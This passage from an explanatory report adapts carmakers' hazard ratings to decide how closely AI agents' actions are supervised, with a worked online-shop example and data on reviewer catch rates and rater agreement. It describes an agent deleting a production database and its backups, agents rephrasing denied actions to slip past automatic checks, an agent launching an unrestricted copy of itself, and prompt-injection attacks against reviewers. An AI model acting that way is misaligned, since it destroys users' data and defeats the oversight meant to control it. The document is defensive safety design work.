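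The incident illustrates what Shinde and colleagues call the gap between designed and achievable fallback. They subtract the designed class from the class that the evidence supports, and if the result is two or more, they treat the claim as invalid unless the design or the conditions of use change. On the illustrative scale above, someone who had seen the undo button in the dashboard might have rated the data loss C1. But the customer could not undo a deletion made through the route the agent took, so the correct rating was C3. A test deletion through the programming interface would have revealed this two-class gap.

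Backups can fail in the same way. TechSpot reports that PocketOS's backups were on the same volume as the live data, so deleting the volume removed both. According to Abdelwahab, Railway eventually recovered the database with all its data, and it keeps offsite disaster backups even for customers who have set up none. But the customer's backups had appeared to be gone, and PocketOS had started to rebuild what it could by hand. The outage lasted 30 hours. When rating controllability, a team should not count a backup that it doesn't know about or cannot restore without the provider's help.

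A team can check a backup's rating by running test restores. If every test succeeds, 29 independent tests are enough for 95% confidence that at least 90% of restores work, and 299 are enough for the same confidence that at least 99% do. A script that restores the latest backup every night would complete 29 tests in a month and 299 in about ten months. The tests also need to resemble the real failure by restoring to a system where the original data no longer exists.

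None of these methods can reverse an effect that has already reached someone else. An apology does not make colleagues forget a medical appointment they have read about. If an agent leaks a password, replacing it prevents further use but doesn't recover anything the thief has already copied. Zhong and colleagues conclude that software has to block access to secrets in advance, because an agent cannot "unread" a secret. Files are not always recoverable either. Of the reported cases with a clear outcome, 40% involved permanent loss.

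### Which safeguards may count

A safeguard should count towards controllability only if it would still exist if the action were in Tier 0, where calls simply run and are logged. This excludes any safeguard that the assigned tier would add. Counting a planned approval, for example, would repeat the circular reasoning described earlier, because the better rating could move the action to a tier without that approval.

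The safeguard also has to be out of the agent's reach, work within the time available, and have passed a test. Some common safeguards compare as follows:

| Safeguard | Does it count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A person's approval of the call | No | Tier 3 imposes it |
| An automatic check before the call | No | Tiers 2 and 3 impose it |
| A later review of sampled calls | No | Tier 1 imposes it |
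| Git history in the agent's own working folder | No | The agent can delete it |
| A user who happens to be watching | Rarely | Evidence that users notice in time is weak |
| A server rule that stops anyone from deleting the main branch | Yes, if the agent cannot change the rule | It applies in every tier |
| A provider's 48-hour hold on deletions | Yes, if the agent cannot cancel it and staff would notice in time | It applies in every tier |
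| An offsite backup | Yes, if staff have tested restoring it | It exists in every tier |

The controllability rating excludes the automatic check, even though the check stopped 89% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. The team should consider that performance when deciding which tier is sufficient, and using it to lower the controllability rating as well would count the same check twice.

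An agent's good record should not affect this rating either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human intervention to an action's risk and reversibility, and relaxing approval requirements once an agent has shown it is reliable. A low error rate may justify relaxing supervision later, but it does not make the remaining errors, such as an email sent by mistake, any easier to stop or reverse.

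If a team lowers a rating because of a safeguard, the lower rating is valid only while that safeguard works. When the engineers of the German road-works truck relied on a steering limit to reduce one rating, the limit itself had to meet the strictest requirements. For an agent, the entry should name the safeguard, the person who maintains it and the date of its last successful test. The team then knows which ratings to revisit if someone shortens the provider's hold or moves the backups.

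The team may also need different ratings for different harms from the same call. With Railway's 48-hour hold, deleting a volume could be C1 for the loss of data, because staff would almost certainly notice within two days. The hold helps less with the outage, which lasts until somebody notices and restores the volume. If the agent deletes the volume late at night when nobody is on call, the customer's service could be offline until morning.

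## From three ratings to an oversight tier

Once a team has rated an action for severity, exposure and controllability, it can look up the result in the carmakers' table. Carmakers use the table to find an ASIL, which determines how strictly engineers have to build a part. The team uses it the same way to find an oversight tier, which determines who or what checks the action.

With agents, as with cars, a hazard deserves more effort if it does more harm, arises more often and is harder to stop. But carmakers have no equivalent of Tier 4, which takes the action away from the agent. The steering of the German road-works truck got ASIL D, and the engineers still had to build it, because a truck needs steering. But a shop doesn't need an agent that can delete its databases, since an employee can delete them instead.

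The mapping below is an illustration and does not come from a published standard.

| Result in the carmakers' table | Oversight tier | What happens to a call |
|---|---|---|
| QM | Tier 0 | It runs, and the software logs it |
| A | Tier 1 | It also runs, and someone later reviews a sample |
| B | Tier 2 | It has to pass an automatic check first |
| C | Tier 3 | It has to pass the check and get a person's approval |
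| D | Tier 4 | The agent has no way to make it |

These pairings come from judgment rather than calculation. There happen to be five results and five tiers, and a more cautious team could start requiring human approval at B, so the mapping needs testing on examples. An action class with several entries in the hazard list takes the strictest tier among them, just as a merged safety goal takes the highest ASIL.

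### A small online shop

Suppose an agent maintains a small online shop. The table shows the worst entry for each of six action classes, with invented ratings.

| Action class | Failure | S | E | C | Result | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the server logs | Reports a fault that doesn't exist | S1 | E4 | C1 | QM | 0 |
| Run the tests | Breaks the test copy of the shop | S1 | E4 | C1 | QM | 0 |
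| Email all customers | Announces a discount by mistake, and the shop has to honour it | S2 | E3 | C3 | B | 2 |
| Alter the live database | Overwrites all customer records | S3 | E3 | C2 | B | 2 |
| Issue refunds | Applies the wrong rule to a whole day's refunds | S2 | E4 | C3 | C | 3 |
| Delete a storage volume | Deletes all past orders together with their only backups | S3 | E1 | C3 | A | 1 |

The refund rating is based on an assumed 40 refunds a day at €30 each. A day of wrong refunds would cost €1,200, just over the shop's €1,000 threshold for S2, so severity is S2. Refunds go out every day, so exposure is E4. Staff check refunds once a day, but the bank sends the money within four hours, so controllability is C3.

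The live database gets C2 because the shop keeps a copy with another provider and has tested restoring it. The past orders and their backups are together on a separate volume. The agent clears out unused storage, and this volume would look unused perhaps once in several years, so the rating is E1. The rating for the tests holds only while the tests cannot reach live data.

All six tiers look defensible except the one for deleting the volume, although some teams would want a person to approve an email to every customer.

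### Rare actions with catastrophic results

Under Tier 1, the deletion runs immediately, and any review would come after the orders and their backups are gone. With daily exposure, the same entry would have scored 10 and been in Tier 4. The E1 rating lowers the score by three points, which puts the deletion in Tier 1 despite the worst possible ratings for severity and controllability.

This matters less for a car, because a part rated ASIL A still has to meet safety requirements before anyone drives the car, while Tier 1 oversight takes effect only after the harm. The rating for rare situations is also the hardest to support with data, so putting a catastrophic action in the lowest tier would depend on the weakest estimate.

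A simple remedy is to assign at least Tier 3 to any entry with both S3 and C3, unless the situation cannot arise. This floor changes only two of the 36 combinations in the carmakers' table. It moves S3, E1, C3 up from Tier 1 and S3, E2, C3 up from Tier 2. The volume deletion now needs an automatic check and a person's approval.

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* has a much broader floor. It scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, and a single 3 puts the whole agent in the top tier, so that many low risks can't cancel out a high one. Its developers acknowledge that this may be too restrictive and could discourage useful but risky tools. In their seven worked examples, four agents reach the top tier and none gets the lowest. The shop's floor requires two extreme ratings instead of one, which keeps the lower tiers in use.

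The shop example also raises a doubt about using exposure ratings in general. If the team assumed E4 for every action, the email and the database change would move to Tier 3 and the volume deletion to Tier 4, while the other three actions would keep their tiers. Rating exposure can only relax supervision, and it often does so for infrequent actions, which take the least work to supervise. For example, a person who approves a monthly customer newsletter has only twelve approvals a year.

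Rating exposure saves work when the agent makes many calls of one kind and few of them are dangerous. If the agent deletes temporary volumes all day, asking a person about each one would produce so many prompts that people stop reading them. Even then, splitting the calls into separate classes is usually better. Deletions of volumes that staff have labelled as temporary can run without approval, provided the agent cannot change the labels, and all other deletions need approval. A small team could reasonably rate exposure only for actions the agent takes often.

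### Estimating how many errors get through

The ratings put actions in order, but they don't show whether a tier gives enough protection. A rough count of errors can:

errors per year = calls per year × share in a hazardous situation × share of those that go wrong

Suppose the shop's agent makes 200,000 calls a year. If 1 in 1,000 occurs in a situation where a failure would do harm, there are 200 hazardous calls, and if the agent gets 20% of those wrong, it makes 40 errors. The catch rates below come from Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers.

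| Supervision | Share of dangerous calls stopped | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 40 |
| A person's approval | 13.6% | About 35 |
| An automatic check | 89% | About 4 |
| Both | 89.6% | About 4 |

The volume of calls, the hazardous share and the error rate are all assumptions. The team can get the first two from logs or a trial, as it does for an exposure rating. The error rate is harder to measure because the team has to set up hazardous situations in a test environment and count the agent's mistakes.

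Figures from OpenAI help show whether the assumptions are plausible. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes how the company's staff use its coding agent, Codex. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, which limits the files and networks the agent can reach. A separate reviewing agent examined the other 720 and denied 7. At that rate, an agent making 200,000 calls a year would get 140 denials, the same order of magnitude as the shop's 200 hazardous calls. The comparison is loose, since the reviewer may deny harmless actions and approve harmful ones, and a coding agent's work differs from a shop's.

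Whether four errors a year are acceptable depends on their severity. Four wrong refunds of €30 cost €120, while losing the customer records even once could close the shop. For the volume deletion, the reduction in risk from an automatic check is a stronger argument for the floor than any precedent. If the dangerous situation arises once a year, the top of the E1 range, and the agent gets it wrong 20% of the time, the shop loses its past orders about once every five years under Tier 1. With an automatic check that stops 89% of errors, it would lose them about once every 45 years.

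By the same figures, adding a person to the automatic check achieves almost nothing, so Tier 3 looks barely better than Tier 2. The argument for Tier 3 is that a person who sees one request in months, and can see the volume's contents, may do better than a tester clicking through prompts in an unfamiliar project. Anthropic warns that its automatic check does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, but its experiment did not measure careful review, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

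### Why the catch rates may not transfer

Automatic checks have performed differently in different tests:

| Test | Share of dangerous actions stopped |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: commands shown to the paid testers | 89% |
| Anthropic: 52 actions that its agents really attempted | 83% |
| Anthropic: 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 94.3% |
| Anthropic: synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements to the check | 93% |
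| OpenAI: synthetic cases of an overeager agent | 90.3% |
| OpenAI: synthetic cases of planted instructions | 99.3% |

The 52 real attempts are probably the closest match to the shop. At the miss rate in those attempts, about seven of the 40 errors would get through instead of four. Because the sample is small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, which would let through between 4 and 12 errors a year.

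Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite shared history. Many of the shop agent's errors would also come from misreading what someone wanted, so its check might do worse than the 89% suggests.

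An outside test makes the high score for planted instructions look less reliable. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 attacks ten times each. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol fell for 19.03% of the attempts with full access and 5.83% with its automatic reviewer switched on, so the reviewer stopped only about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and the test used a different model version and many browser tasks, so the two results do not contradict each other. They do show that a catch rate can change considerably with the setting. No attack succeeded against Anthropic's models with the automatic check on, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the test provides little evidence about the check itself.

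Stopping more errors also means blocking more harmless work. Anthropic's check has two stages: a fast filter that leans towards blocking, and a slower review of whatever the filter flags. On 10,000 real tool calls, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless ones, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. At those rates, the shop's 200,000 calls a year would produce roughly 17,000 false alarms with the filter alone and 800 with both stages. But the second stage raised the miss rate on the 52 real attempts from 6.6% to 17%. A team could use only the strict filter for its few S3 actions, because a false alarm there only delays work by a few minutes, while a miss could put the shop out of business.

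The estimate also assumes that the agent attempts each error only once. After a denial, though, the agent looks for another way to finish the task. If it tried the same mistake in a new form and the check judged each attempt independently, the chance of getting past a check that catches 89% of errors would rise from 11% to 21% after two attempts and 30% after three. Claude Code limits this by returning to manual approval after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. Most new attempts are probably not repeats, since Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of its denials.

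### How other schemes sort actions

Companies and researchers have proposed several other ways to decide how much supervision an action needs. For example, OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends rating every tool as low, medium or high risk. High-risk tools can then trigger an automatic check or a request to a person. The table compares this rating scheme with four schemes from earlier sections.

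| Scheme | What it rates | Main criteria | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahidika | Single actions | Stakes and reversibility | How often the danger arises |
| TrustX | Whole agent systems | Twelve dimensions, including autonomy, blast radius and reversibility | Differences between one agent's actions, and frequency |
| Claude Code, by Anthropic | Single tool calls | Type of tool, location of the change, block rules and what the user asked for | A severity scale, and frequency |
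| OpenAI's guide | Tools | Write access, reversibility, account permissions and financial impact | A rule for combining the four criteria, and frequency |
| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Moments when a person should decide | High stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user | Any scoring scale |

None of the five rates frequency, which supports the doubt about exposure, at least for choosing a tier. But a team that never estimates frequency cannot predict how many approval requests its staff will get or how many errors will get through.

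Bahidika's customer service examples offer a check on the shop's tiers. The agent may look up an order freely and send a standard reply with a notice to the user, but it needs approval for a refund and may not change a legal agreement. The refund matches the shop's Tier 3. Across Bahidika's examples, reading is usually in the lowest tier, internal changes come next, changes that outsiders can see need approval, and actions with legal or safety consequences are in the highest tier. By that pattern, the email to all customers should need a person's approval, so the shop's Tier 2 is probably too lenient for it.

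TrustX's scoring guide assigns a 3 for full authority to carry out transactions, which would put an agent that handles purchases and payments in the top tier. Surprisingly, the worked example gives such an agent a 1 for authority to act and a 1 for reversibility, and places it in the middle tier. The framework also averages the twelve scores to separate low from medium risk, but the average never affects the result, because any agent with an average of 1.5 or more has at least one score of 2 or 3, which already rules out the lowest tier.

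Claude Code relies more on context. Reading files needs no check, and neither does editing files inside the project, where the user can review changes through version control. Most other actions go to an automatic check, which Anthropic says has rules for soft and hard denials. A specific request from the user can override a soft denial, so "force-push this branch" permits a force-push but "clean up the repo" does not. The user can't override a hard denial, which by default covers sending private data outside. The shop could adopt the same distinction by letting an exact instruction count as the approval that Tier 3 requires.

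OpenAI applies a similar idea in Codex. *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (2026) describes four risk levels for the actions that Codex's reviewer examines. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them, high-risk actions need sufficient authorisation from the user, and the reviewer always denies critical-risk actions. This is more precise than the advice in OpenAI's guide, where a refund tool has the same rating whether the refund is €5 or €5,000.

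Following IMDA's framework, the Singapore scheme also calls for a person's decision when an agent behaves unusually. A tier set before launch does not change if an agent that normally issues 40 refunds a day issues 400 in an hour. Bahidika proposes two mechanisms that could catch such cases. A circuit breaker halts the agent and alerts an operator after repeated failures or anomalous behaviour, and an action budget pauses the agent once its spending or number of calls passes a limit. A team can add either to any tier.

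### Removing a hazard before supervising it

Workplace safety has a long-standing ranking called the hierarchy of controls. It puts removing a hazard first, then replacing it with something safer, then adding a physical barrier. Procedures and protective equipment come last because they depend on people doing the right thing every time. Approval prompts are procedures, so a team should first see whether it can change the agent's tools or permissions. Such changes can lower the ratings themselves:

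| Change | Rating before | Rating after | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment service refuses more than €500 of refunds a day | S2 E4 C3 | S1 E4 C3 | 3 to 2 |
| Emails to all customers use fixed templates without prices | S2 E3 C3 | S1 E3 C3 | 2 to 1 |
| The agent's database account can change only product pages | S3 E3 C2 | S1 E4 C1 | 2 to 0 |
| The backups of past orders move to an account the agent can't reach | S3 E1 C3 | S3 E1 C2 | 3 to 0 |

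These ratings are also invented. In the third row, exposure goes up because the agent edits product pages every day, but a wrong page does little harm and staff can easily restore it.

The team should be cautious about the drop from Tier 3 to Tier 0 in the last row, because only the backup would then protect the past orders. The backup therefore needs to be treated as strictly as the German truck's steering limit was. An easier solution is to give the agent credentials that cannot delete volumes. An employee can handle the occasional deletion, and the team no longer has to decide how rare the dangerous case is.

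*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls least privilege, giving an agent only the access its current task needs, one of the clearest areas of emerging agreement. It recommends adjusting that access as the task changes instead of fixing it at launch. It also cites Anthropic's argument that a sandbox has to restrict both files and network connections, because a compromised agent can use whichever one is open to get around the restriction on the other.

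Sandboxes also save people's time. In OpenAI's snapshot, the sandbox left only 720 of 10,000 actions for review, and after automatic review only three stopped for a person. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the feature keeps the sandbox's limits in place and changes only the reviewer at its boundary. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* also recommends isolated environments even when the automatic check is on.

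Restrictions can backfire if they make ordinary work too difficult. Trębacz and colleagues found that frustrated users switch to full access or write rules that are far too broad, such as allowing every command that begins with "python". One configuration file always allowed Codex to start an unrestricted copy of itself. A team that takes away a dangerous tool should therefore provide a safer one for the same job.

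The method of enforcement also matters. Anthropic says that Claude Code's deny rules apply in every mode, including the one that skips all permission prompts, but that a rule blocking a pattern of shell commands leaves the shell itself available. For example, a rule against the usual delete command would not stop a script that deletes files some other way.

Rules that require approval for a command can miss it when the agent phrases it differently. Anthropic warns that a rule for commands starting with "git push" misses the same command if an option comes between the two words. For a Tier 4 action such as deleting a storage volume, it is better to enforce the decision through the cloud provider's permissions, because they apply however the agent phrases the command.

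### Splitting a requirement between safeguards

Sometimes the agent needs a dangerous action and no single safeguard is good enough. Carmakers have a formal method for this, called ASIL decomposition, which divides one strict requirement between two redundant parts with lower levels. Both parts have to fail before anyone is in danger. *ASIL Decomposition (Automotive)*, a guide to applying the method to AI, lists these permitted splits, among others:

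| Original level | Possible split |
|---|---|
| D | B and B, or C and A |
| C | B and A |
| B | A and A |

If levels A to D count as 1 to 4, the two parts add up to the original in every split the guide allows except C into A and A, which is probably a mistake. The guide justifies the method by multiplying probabilities. If each part fails one time in 10,000, both fail together one time in 100 million. These figures don't match the failure rates the guide gives for the levels elsewhere, so they are best read as an illustration.

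The multiplication is valid only if the parts fail independently. The guide therefore calls for different designs, different development teams and separate hardware, along with an analysis of any single event that could make both parts fail. It warns that two AI models may have learned the same biases from the same training data, and that one misleading input can cause errors in both.

Tier 3 resembles such a split, since a call has to pass both an automatic check and a person. The guide recommends including a person because people fail in fundamentally different ways from AI. Anthropic's experiment only partly supports this. If the testers and the check had failed independently, the testers should have caught about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the check missed, but they caught six. The commands that the check missed were apparently harder for people to recognise as well.

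Two checks that run on similar models could overlap even more. Suppose a second check also misses 11% of dangerous calls. If its misses were independent of the first check's, only about 1.2% of dangerous calls would get past both, or about one error every two years at the shop's rate of 40 a year. If both checks missed the same calls, the second would add nothing, and about four errors a year would still get through. The team can't tell how much the misses overlap without testing both checks on the same cases.

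The agent and the model that checks it can also share causes of failure. Anthropic and OpenAI have each used one of their own models as the reviewer. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls from the reviewer, so that neither the agent nor an attacker's text can sway it toward a bad decision. This removes one shared cause of failure, but it does not help when both models misread a vague request in the same way, which seems to have happened in many of the misses among the 52 real attempts.

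Shared instructions are another common cause. According to Anthropic, the check in Claude Code reads the same project instructions as the agent, so a mistaken line in them could mislead both. Anthropic does prevent the check from taking its own settings from project files, because otherwise anyone who could edit those files could add permissions.

It is better to pair an automatic check with a safeguard that does not use a model. The shop could combine the check with the €500 limit at the payment service. The limit cannot distinguish a deserved refund from a fraudulent one, but it still applies when the agent and the check have both misread the customer's message.

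## How far raters disagree, and what reduces it

Every tier in the shop example depends on ratings that somebody chose, and a colleague might have chosen differently. Suppose three people rate the entry in which the agent overwrites all customer records in the live database. They agree on S3 and E3, and they know that the shop keeps a copy with another provider, but they differ on controllability:

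| Rater's view | C | Result | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff would notice at once, and the restore always works | C1 | A | 1 |
| Staff would usually notice, but a restore can fail | C2 | B | 2 |
| The next backup might replace the good copy before anyone notices | C3 | C | 3 |

Depending on the rater, the command could run immediately or have to wait for a person.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same rating. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026), two assessors scored 15 security controls in each of two open-source AI projects, from 0 (missing) to 3 (strongest). They gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases, or 60%.

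Some of those matches would have happened by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by using how often each assessor gave each score:

| Score | Times A gave it | Times B gave it | Matches expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 12 | 13 × 12 / 30 = 5.2 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 × 7 / 30 = 1.6 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 × 9 / 30 = 2.7 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 × 2 / 30 = 0.1 |

Chance alone would produce about 9.6 matches, so

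kappa = (18 − 9.6) / (30 − 9.6) = 0.41

The assessors achieved 41% of the possible improvement over chance.

Plain kappa treats a near miss like a complete mismatch. In 11 of the 12 disagreements, the scores were only one level apart, so 29 of the 30 pairs (96.7%) were within one level. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. With linear weights, a gap of two levels counts twice as much as a gap of one, and kappa rises to 0.58. With quadratic weights, it counts four times as much, and kappa rises to 0.73. All three kappas describe the same scores, but plain kappa, the lowest, is the most relevant to a team setting tiers because a one-level difference can change the tier.

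Exact agreement is especially misleading when dangerous actions are rare. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three annotators used one rubric to mark which of an agent's 56 actions called for an intervention. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions, but there was no action that all three flagged. The two who flagged 6 and 15 had none in common, yet they gave the same answer for 35 of the 56 actions (63%) because neither flagged those 35. Their kappa was −0.18, meaning they agreed less often than chance would predict.

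Gwet's AC2, a newer measure, estimates chance agreement differently and is less sensitive to rare classes. With two possible answers, it estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of actions that the raters flagged. For the same two annotators, q is 0.19 and chance agreement is 0.30, which gives a coefficient of 0.46, compared with a kappa of −0.18. This correction is reasonable when raters agree on almost everything and kappa is low only because one class is rare. But a team looking for the few actions that need a person would learn more from kappa here, because the two annotators never flagged the same action.

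None of these measures shows whether a rating is correct. Two raters who trust a backup that stopped working a month ago will agree on the wrong rating, C1.

### Twelve practitioners rate the same vehicle

Khastgir and colleagues tested the carmakers' procedure in a workshop with 12 practitioners from Europe and North America. Eight were functional safety specialists who had joined international committee discussions on ISO 26262, and the other four were engineers who applied its principles in their work. The participants rated two hazardous events for a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h, an emergency stop button, and no steering wheel or pedals. In one event the pod drives into a pedestrian or cyclist, and in the other it brakes when it shouldn't.

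Three groups of four participants rated the same two events in four 25-minute rounds, and each group had to reach a consensus. The researchers reshuffled the groups after the first and third rounds but kept each group's moderator. Before the third round, they handed out rules for rating severity and controllability.

| Round | Rules | Pod hits a pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes when it shouldn't |
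|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B, C | QM, A, B |
| 2 | No | QM, C, C | QM, A, A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different results | Three different results |
| 4 | Yes | Still up to two levels apart | A, A, A |

In the second round, one group decided that hitting a pedestrian needed no safety requirements beyond normal practice, while the other two gave it the second-strictest level. In the next round, the same groups gave three different results for each event, although Khastgir and colleagues had expected the rules to bring the groups closer together.

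The groups agreed less in the last round than their overall ratings suggest. All three gave the unwanted braking an A, but two rated its severity S1 and the third rated it S2. Different ratings can produce the same A. For example, S1, E4, C2 and S2, E4, C1 both add up to 7. For both events, the controllability ratings spread further apart once the groups had the rules.

Khastgir and colleagues wrote no rule for rating exposure because they and other experts had concluded that it would almost certainly be E4. But exposure ratings for the collision varied more than either of the other ratings. No group changed its exposure ratings between the second and third rounds, when group membership stayed the same, so the variation came from differences between groups.

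The participants' explanations suggest why the rules didn't work better. Each group had made its own assumptions about the pod and the hazard. The researchers had shortened the rules to save time, so the groups had to fill in missing details, such as whether a collision was head-on or from the side. The severity rules also depended on speed, which the event description did not state. If the pod hits a pedestrian walking at 5 km/h, the rules give S2 when the pod is travelling at 15 km/h and S3 at 20 km/h, so two groups could follow the same rule correctly and get different ratings. One group added that experts from different cultures view severity and exposure differently.

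The workshop was small. No comparison group worked through all four rounds without rules, so the results can't separate the effect of the rules from the effects of practice and reshuffling. They do show that experienced people can disagree by several levels about a simple vehicle.

Rules can also lead people to agree on a wrong answer. Khastgir and colleagues told the participants not to question whether the rules were valid, and left that question for later work. When a pod with strong brakes is less than six metres and less than one second from an obstacle, one rule assigns C2 below 11 km/h but C1 between 11 and 16 km/h, so the slower pod counts as harder to control. That seems backwards, but groups that followed the rule would still agree.

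People also disagree with their own earlier ratings. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) surveyed 196 users of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used method for rating the severity of security flaws. In a follow-up with 59 of them nine months later, 68% gave a different severity rating than they had before.

### Whether experts judge controllability better

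Controllability depends on how people react, so specialists who study those reactions might rate it more consistently. *Confidence and Reliability in Driving Simulator Based Expert Reviews of ADAS Controllability* (2015) tested this by comparing 15 controllability experts with 49 ordinary drivers in seven simulated situations involving partly automated driving. It examined how consistently the experts repeated their own ratings and how confident both groups felt.

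*Influence of Expertise on the Judgment of Controllability*, by Galaske, Farid and Bengler, describes a similar experiment in a BMW simulator with 19 experts and 33 people with little or no experience of driver assistance. Each participant went through four critical situations twice and rated how disturbing they were. The situations included the steering pulling to the right on a straight road and the car prompting the driver to take over because of an obstacle ahead.

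The spread of ratings differed significantly between the groups in only one of the eight trials, which is little evidence that expertise made the ratings more precise. The experts may simply be more cautious, since their median danger rating was higher in all eight trials, although the difference was statistically significant in only three. Repeating a situation affected both groups about equally. These samples are too small to rule out a modest advantage for experts, but they give a team little reason to expect that more experienced raters will agree more closely.

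Carmakers can also test controllability directly. Under an industry code of practice that Galaske and colleagues describe, 20 ordinary drivers try the system, and it passes for C2 only if none of them fails. Even that result gives 95% confidence only that at least 86% of drivers could cope, which is below the 90% that C2 requires. For an agent, restoring a backup as a test serves the same purpose and is much easier to repeat.

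### Ratings of agents' actions and threats

Some studies of agents report much better agreement. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, examined threats to the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's scheme for agents to make payments on a user's behalf. After one person had scored the threats, eight others from universities and industry applied the same rubric to 25 of them. Each did two practice examples and then rated 15 threats by answering 21 questions per threat, such as whether the attacker needs special privileges and how far the agent acts on its own. The researchers turned the answers into a score from 0 to 10 and then into a severity band such as Medium or High.

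| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Ratings in the same band as the original rater's | 111 of 120 (92.5%) |
| Exact agreement between pairs of the eight raters | 92.3% |
| Gwet's AC2, quadratic weights | 0.984 (95% interval 0.963 to 1.000) |
| Krippendorff's alpha, quadratic weights | 0.802 (95% interval 0.520 to 0.978) |

Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, has a wide interval, which reflects the small sample of 25 threats. The near-perfect AC2 is partly due to quadratic weights, which give generous credit for near misses. The questionnaire also fixed the setting for each threat, so the raters could not disagree about where it took place. Agreement with the original rater shows that other people can reproduce that person's judgement, but it does not show that the judgement was right.

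Other results depend heavily on what people had to rate. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), three annotators saw the full scenario for each of 84 agent actions and labelled the action's safety. All three agreed on 70. The researchers had dropped eight unclear samples from the study, but a team has to rate every action its agent needs, including the unclear ones.

In *AgentBoundary* (2026), annotators rated the risk of agents' tool calls on a four-level scale and agreed exactly in 91.5% of comparisons, a figure not corrected for chance. Counting ratings one level apart as agreement raised it only to 91.7%, so nearly all the ratings that disagreed differed by two or three levels. In Huang and colleagues' exercise, nearly all differed by one level. A team therefore can't assume that raters who disagree will be close.

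*Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' tools into five reversibility classes, from R0 to R4. When one of its authors reviewed 148 of the draft ratings, 75 stayed the same, 67 went up and only 6 went down. The reviewer mostly approved ratings that an AI system had proposed, so these counts do not measure agreement between independent people. But such one-sided changes suggest a difference in assumptions, not just random variation. The study mentions differences over who can carry out a recovery and whether to include a failure that is merely possible. A team could settle both questions once for the whole list of tools.

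### Why bands agree better than the scores beneath them

The payment study's bands are wide enough to absorb many differences between raters. Its score is the average of two numbers, multiplied by 0.97:

score = (CVSS score + agent score) / 2 × 0.97

Two raters can disagree on a factor and still put a threat in the same band. The agent score adds up ten factors, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. A half-point difference on one factor changes the final score by about 0.24, and the Medium band runs from 4.0 to 6.9. In one of Aviv and colleagues' examples, an attacker reuses a payment authorisation. The threat scores 6.3 if one agent is involved and 6.7 if several are, so two raters could disagree about the number of agents and both rate it Medium. Differences in opposite directions can also cancel out, as they did in the last round of the pod workshop.

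In the carmakers' table, rating differences are much more likely to change the result. If the ratings add up to 5 or less, a one-step change in a single rating has no effect because the result stays QM. If they add up to 7 or more, any such change alters the result. Suppose two raters match 90% of the time on each of the three ratings, and their mismatches are independent. They will match on all three for only 73% of entries. If they match 60% of the time on each rating, as Huang and colleagues' assessors did, that falls to 22%. Some of the remaining entries will still get the same tier, but a team should not expect its tiers to match as often as the payment study's bands.

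### Language models as raters

Having a language model do the rating might avoid these disagreements. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SAFARI* on 3,000 hazard analysis cases from carmaking projects. All the cases involve one malfunction, in which a car produces unrequested drive force, and each specifies the driving situation in detail, including speeds, weather and the position of other road users. After training on shared examples, two safety engineers reviewed each case independently and agreed on about 90% of the annotations. A senior engineer settled the rest.

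Nine models then rated 1,000 test cases, with three solved examples to guide them. Wu and colleagues measured the results with macro-F1. For each class, such as ASIL B, the F1 score combines how many of the model's answers in that class are right with how many of the true cases it finds. Macro-F1 is the average over all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one, and a perfect score is 1. These are the best results:

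| Rating | Best model | A few fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.514 | 0.444 |
| Exposure | 0.318 | 0.113 |
| Controllability | 0.216 | 0.145 |
| ASIL | 0.261 | 0.171 |

The fixed rules were deliberately crude. For example, the controllability rule assigned C2 if the car had no driver or the other road user was too close, and C0 otherwise. It still beat 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

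A single wrong rating can make the overall result wrong. In one case, a car is slowing from 40 km/h as a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead. The engineers rated it S3, E4, C1, which gives ASIL B. The model gave the same severity and exposure ratings but rated controllability C3, which gives ASIL D. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model's rating reflected how bad a collision would be and didn't account for the room the driver had to react.

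Asking the models to write out their reasoning first made the most dangerous kind of error more common. Among cases that the engineers had rated A, B or C, the share that models wrongly rated QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. For ASIL C, the highest level in the data, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. Under the shop's mapping, these errors would put an action that needs a check or a person's approval in Tier 0. Writing out the reasoning did improve the models' estimates of how quickly a fault leads to harm.

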